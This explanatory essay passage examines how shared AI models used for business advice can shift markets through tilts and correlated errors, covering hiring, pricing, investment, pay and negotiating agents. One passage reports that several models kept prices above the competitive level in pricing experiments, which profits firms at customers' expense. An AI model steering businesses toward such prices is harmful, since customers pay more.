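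The loss disappears if the algorithm is much better than the reviewers. If it ranked the good candidate first 70% of the time and second 20% of the time, two firms using it would between them hire her 90% of the time. The danger is therefore greatest when a shared model is only slightly better than the judgement it replaces.

Even then, the loss is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when each firm chooses the advice that is best for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of advice would achieve. This holds for any number of firms and sources of advice. Losing half the value would still be very bad, but that is a worst case. In the example, the firms achieve 80% out of a possible 84%.

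The guarantee requires every source of advice to be at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. It weakens as the advice becomes more biased, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that it fails completely if the bias is bad enough. A model with a tilt that makes it overrate anyone with "AI" in their job title could rank weaker candidates above stronger ones more often than not, and then the limit of one half might not apply.

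### When agreement helps

Choices are *strategic complements* if a firm gains more from a choice when more of the other firms make it too. Suppose each firm picks one of two formats for electronic invoices, A or B, and earns an amount equal to the share of firms using the same format. If 60% pick A, the average firm earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If a model's tilt raises A's share to 65.25%, the average rises to about 0.55. The tilt helps because it moves more firms to the format that most already use, and it does so even if the model has no information about invoices.

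But a tilt can also lead firms to settle on the worse format. Suppose each firm using format A earns the share of firms that use A, while each firm using B earns 1.2 times the share that use B. A firm then does better with A only if more than 54.5% of firms use A. If 52% would pick A without advice, firms gradually move to B until each earns 1.2. A tilt of 5.25 points toward A raises the starting share to 57.25%, so firms gradually move to A and earn 1 each. No firm can then gain by switching alone, so they stay with A even if the model later changes its advice.

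Complements can also help firms at other people's expense. High prices are an example, because a firm has less reason to keep its price low when its rivals charge more. If models keep prices above the competitive level, as several did in the pricing experiments, firms profit because their customers pay more.

A simple formula covers the milder cases in both directions. If each firm moves its own choice by b points when the average moves by one point, then

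final shift = initial shift / (1 − b)

as long as b is below 1. With substitutes, b is negative. A b of −1 cuts the 5.25 points to 2.6. With complements, b is positive, and a b of 0.5 raises them to 10.5.

The production experiment by Rebholz and colleagues shows this kind of reduction with real people. Each participant's best output fell by one unit for every unit increase in the average output of the other two, so b was −1. The hidden cut of 8.25 units in the advice should therefore have lowered output by only 4.1 units if everyone followed the advice exactly. Output actually fell by 3.3 units compared with unbiased individual advice. Advice from a language model might not adjust to competitors in the same way.

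### Different models, similar mistakes

If firms use different models, the models' tilts may partly cancel. In the patience tests, for instance, models gave different answers about whether the same five-year project was worthwhile. If half the followers used a model with a gap of +35 points and half used one with a gap of −15, the average gap would be 10 points and the shift 1.5 points instead of 5.25. The shift therefore depends on the models' market shares as well as their tilts.

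Using different models only partly prevents correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set of questions, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 13% by chance.

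Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since people would also choose an especially tempting wrong answer more often, and Kim and colleagues don't compare the models with people. But they found that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors agreed, even when the models came from different companies. Being from the same company added only about two percentage points of agreement on the first set of questions. Today's models are much more accurate than the ones in this study, so their errors may be even more alike, but we can't tell from these data.

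After removing the agreement expected by chance, 60% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. Assuming errors in business advice are equally correlated, which is only a guess, the standard deviation in the earlier example would fall from 7.7 points to about 5 if every follower used a different model, still much larger than the 1.6 points for independent choices.

Kim and colleagues also tested this in a simulated job market with real résumés. Every firm had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. That share would have been 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated, and 75% if all 20 had used the same model. Some of the rejected applicants were surely unsuitable, so not all of the 20% were wrongly rejected.

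### Caution and investment

Buchanan and Foster argue that a model's attitude to risk affects how resources are allocated once many choices in the same market are delegated to it. Caution that makes sense for one firm could be costly across a thousand. In the earlier example, the safe plan returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the risky plan returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. A firm that can't survive a terrible year may be right to choose the safe plan. But if 1,000 firms took the risky plan and their results were independent, their average return would have a standard deviation of only 1.1%. An investor who owned a small part of every firm would want them all to take the risky plan. A shift of 5.25 points towards the safe plan would lower the average return by about 0.3 percentage points.

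Company results are correlated, since a recession hurts most firms at once. With a correlation of 0.2 between any two firms, the standard deviation of the average would be about 16%, and caution would be much easier to justify.

It isn't clear that models would make firms more cautious on average. Even a risk-averse model would do so only if it chose more cautiously than the firms would themselves. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, models were about as cautious as the average person, which would make the difference close to zero. Reasoning models were nearly risk neutral when the odds were stated, so they could offset the caution of managers, who may avoid good risks because their jobs depend on a single company.

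### Discount rates and long projects

Patience is probably the clearest case in which a tilt could correct a human bias. A company with a 10% hurdle rate rejects a project that returns $140 on $100 after five years. If the $140 is certain and the company can borrow at 6%, it would owe about $134 by then, so it has turned down a profit of about $6. Most models in the patience tests had implied rates low enough to accept it.

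Suppose 70% of firms should approve a certain type of long project, but only 50% do, and a model recommends it 85% of the time. If 15% of firms follow the model, the share approving the project rises to 55.25%, closer to the right 70%. Although the model recommends the project too often, approvals would exceed 70% only if more than about 57% of firms followed it.

These figures are invented. A model that ignores the hurdle rate's margin for failed projects will also approve some bad ones. Long projects are substitutes to some extent, because when many firms build factories at the same time, interest rates and construction costs rise and some of the projects stop being worthwhile.

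### Equality and pay

In the worker test by Fish and colleagues, several models earned only about 72% of the maximum revenue because they kept pay nearly equal. Suppose a firm would have given up 5% of the maximum for more equal pay. Following the model would then lower its revenue by a further 23 percentage points. If 15% of firms follow the model, average revenue across all firms falls by about 3.5% of the maximum. This is an upper estimate at best, because the prompt explicitly asked for equal pay and real staffing decisions may leave more room for compromise.

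The effect would also depend on what other employers do. A very productive worker who gets average pay can move to a firm that still gives the best-paid tasks to its fastest staff. If only a few firms equalised pay, they could therefore lose their most productive workers. If nearly every firm did, those workers would have nowhere better to go and each firm would find equal pay easier to maintain, so equal pay is in this respect a strategic complement. Productive workers would lose out and lower-paid workers would benefit, so whether the overall result is good depends on how much weight each group's interests get.

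### Pro-AI advice and capital

In the tests by Trabelsi and colleagues, models overestimated the salary premium for AI jobs by about 7.3%. If 15% of employers based their offers on such estimates, average AI pay would rise by about 1.1%. It could rise further if other employers matched the offers.

The effect on investment is harder to estimate because Trabelsi and colleagues measured lists and estimates, not where money went. If the advice sends more founders and investors into AI, they will compete for the same customers, engineers and computer chips, much like the firms crowding into the premium market. But new AI companies can also help one another by training engineers and supporting suppliers that others can use later.

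The models may add little to what executives already believe. Batchelder reports that 85% of executives in the Charter survey were at least somewhat optimistic about AI's effect on their organisation. If 80% of firms would invest in AI anyway and a model recommends it 95% of the time, the gap is only 15 points. The shift would then be 2.25 points, even though almost every firm that asks gets the same answer.

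### Instructions and private information

Firms also give models different instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that negotiated the price of a used Toyota. The buyer could get the car from a dealer for $22,000 and the seller could trade it in for $18,000, so they were bargaining over $4,000. All participants had the goal of getting as much of this money as possible, and they could test their instructions as often as they liked.

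The agents' results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. They would have varied less if the model's defaults had dominated. The wording of the instructions explained 63% of the variation, and the writers' personal characteristics explained about 17%. Using a more capable model made little difference. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites a competition with 182,812 negotiations that also pointed to prompting strategy as a central cause of differences in results.

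This is good evidence against delegation making every firm behave identically. It is weaker evidence against a shared tilt, because results can vary widely around an average that has moved. If every agent conceded $200 too much, the spread of results would stay the same. Bargaining would also hide such a tilt, since the concessions of a generous buyer and a generous seller roughly cancel out. Firms choosing between premium and low-cost products have no opposite side to cancel the tilt.

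Private information can reduce both the tilt and the correlation. A manager may know that her largest customer is about to leave or that her factory can't make a premium product. If she includes such facts in her prompt and the model uses them properly, the advice she gets should differ from what her competitors get. The studies of strategic advice found mixed evidence on whether models use such facts properly.

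The participants in the car experiment wrote detailed playbooks and had a financial reason to improve them. A manager who asks for "a sensible plan" in one line leaves much more to the model's defaults, and so do her competitors if they ask the same way. She could write down what she would do and why before she consults the model. She would then notice when its advice changed her view and have an independent opinion to compare it with.
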